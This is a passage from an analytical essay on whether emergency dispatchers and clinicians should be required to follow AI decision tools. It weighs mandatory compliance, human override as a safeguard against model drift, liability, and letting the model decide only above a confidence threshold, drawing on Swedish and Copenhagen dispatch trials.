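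Experiments with newer AI systems strengthen this argument. Clinicians with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, and on the written kidney cases the gap was 20 percentage points. The Swedish estimate for full compliance also suggests that the model would do better than dispatchers who could override it.

The argument is much weaker for the Copenhagen alerts because it is based only on the patients in cardiac arrest. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have sent about 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised, and other patients might have waited longer for an ambulance. Zicari and colleagues themselves say that one of the biggest risks in this case is an incorrect system overruling a correct dispatcher. A dispatcher who can hear the patient talking should not have to treat the call as a cardiac arrest.

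Requiring staff to follow a tool also removes a safeguard against undiscovered errors. A model can get worse after a change in patients or record-keeping, and a sudden rise in overrides may be the first sign. Staff who aren't allowed to override can't give this warning, and they may gradually lose the skill to notice the problem. The radiologists who accepted most of the wrong suggestions on mammograms were free to reject them, which shows how quickly people can stop correcting a tool.

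If dispatchers had to follow the tool, it would be unfair to hold them liable for decisions they were not allowed to make, so the centre or the manufacturer would have to accept liability. European ethics guidelines for AI also recognise a person's right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when it significantly affects them. And dispatchers may not comply with an order to follow the tool, just as the German dispatchers worked around their fixed list of questions.

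A centre could require the check but leave the decision to the dispatcher. Copenhagen seems to have done this by instructing dispatchers to ask again about consciousness and breathing, although accounts of the protocol differ. Following the rule takes little time even when the alert is false. The rule would be more useful if the software also recorded whether the dispatcher had asked, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the rule failed or dispatchers did not follow it.

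### Letting the model decide only when it is confident

Under selective delegation, the model's decision is binding only when its confidence is above a set level, where it is most likely to be right. Staff decide the remaining cases. This spares them from having to interpret a confidence display, and the Swedish dispatchers apparently did not interpret theirs.

Spangler and colleagues estimated after the trial that letting the model decide wherever the mark was red would have raised accuracy from 68.3% to 71.8%. The odds ratio compared with the control arm would have been 1.53 (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.97). The published rates imply that about 43% of the marks were red, so the model would have decided fewer than half of the situations while achieving about 90% of the improvement expected from full compliance (3.5 of 3.9 percentage points).

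These figures are promising, but they come from an unplanned calculation that assumes dispatchers would handle the orange situations as before. They might instead pay more attention, because they would have fewer decisions to make, or less, because they had got used to the model deciding. The red marks were also wrong more than a fifth of the time. Under selective delegation, a dispatcher could no longer correct those errors, even if a nurse had just told her that another patient was getting worse.

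The confidence needed to justify delegation also depends on how much harm an error can do. The Swedish patients were all low priority, and the model only chose which of them would get the first ambulance. A wrong decision about a possible cardiac arrest is far more serious, and 78.5% accuracy would be much too low for software that could decide on its own not to send help.

A trial could randomise the red situations, with the model's choice binding in one arm and advisory in the other. Dispatchers who could override red marks made the correct decision in about 70% of those situations, compared with 78.5% for the model alone. Detecting that difference with 80% power would require about 900 red situations. At the original trial's recruitment rates, the two Swedish centres would need roughly four years to collect them, so including more centres would help.
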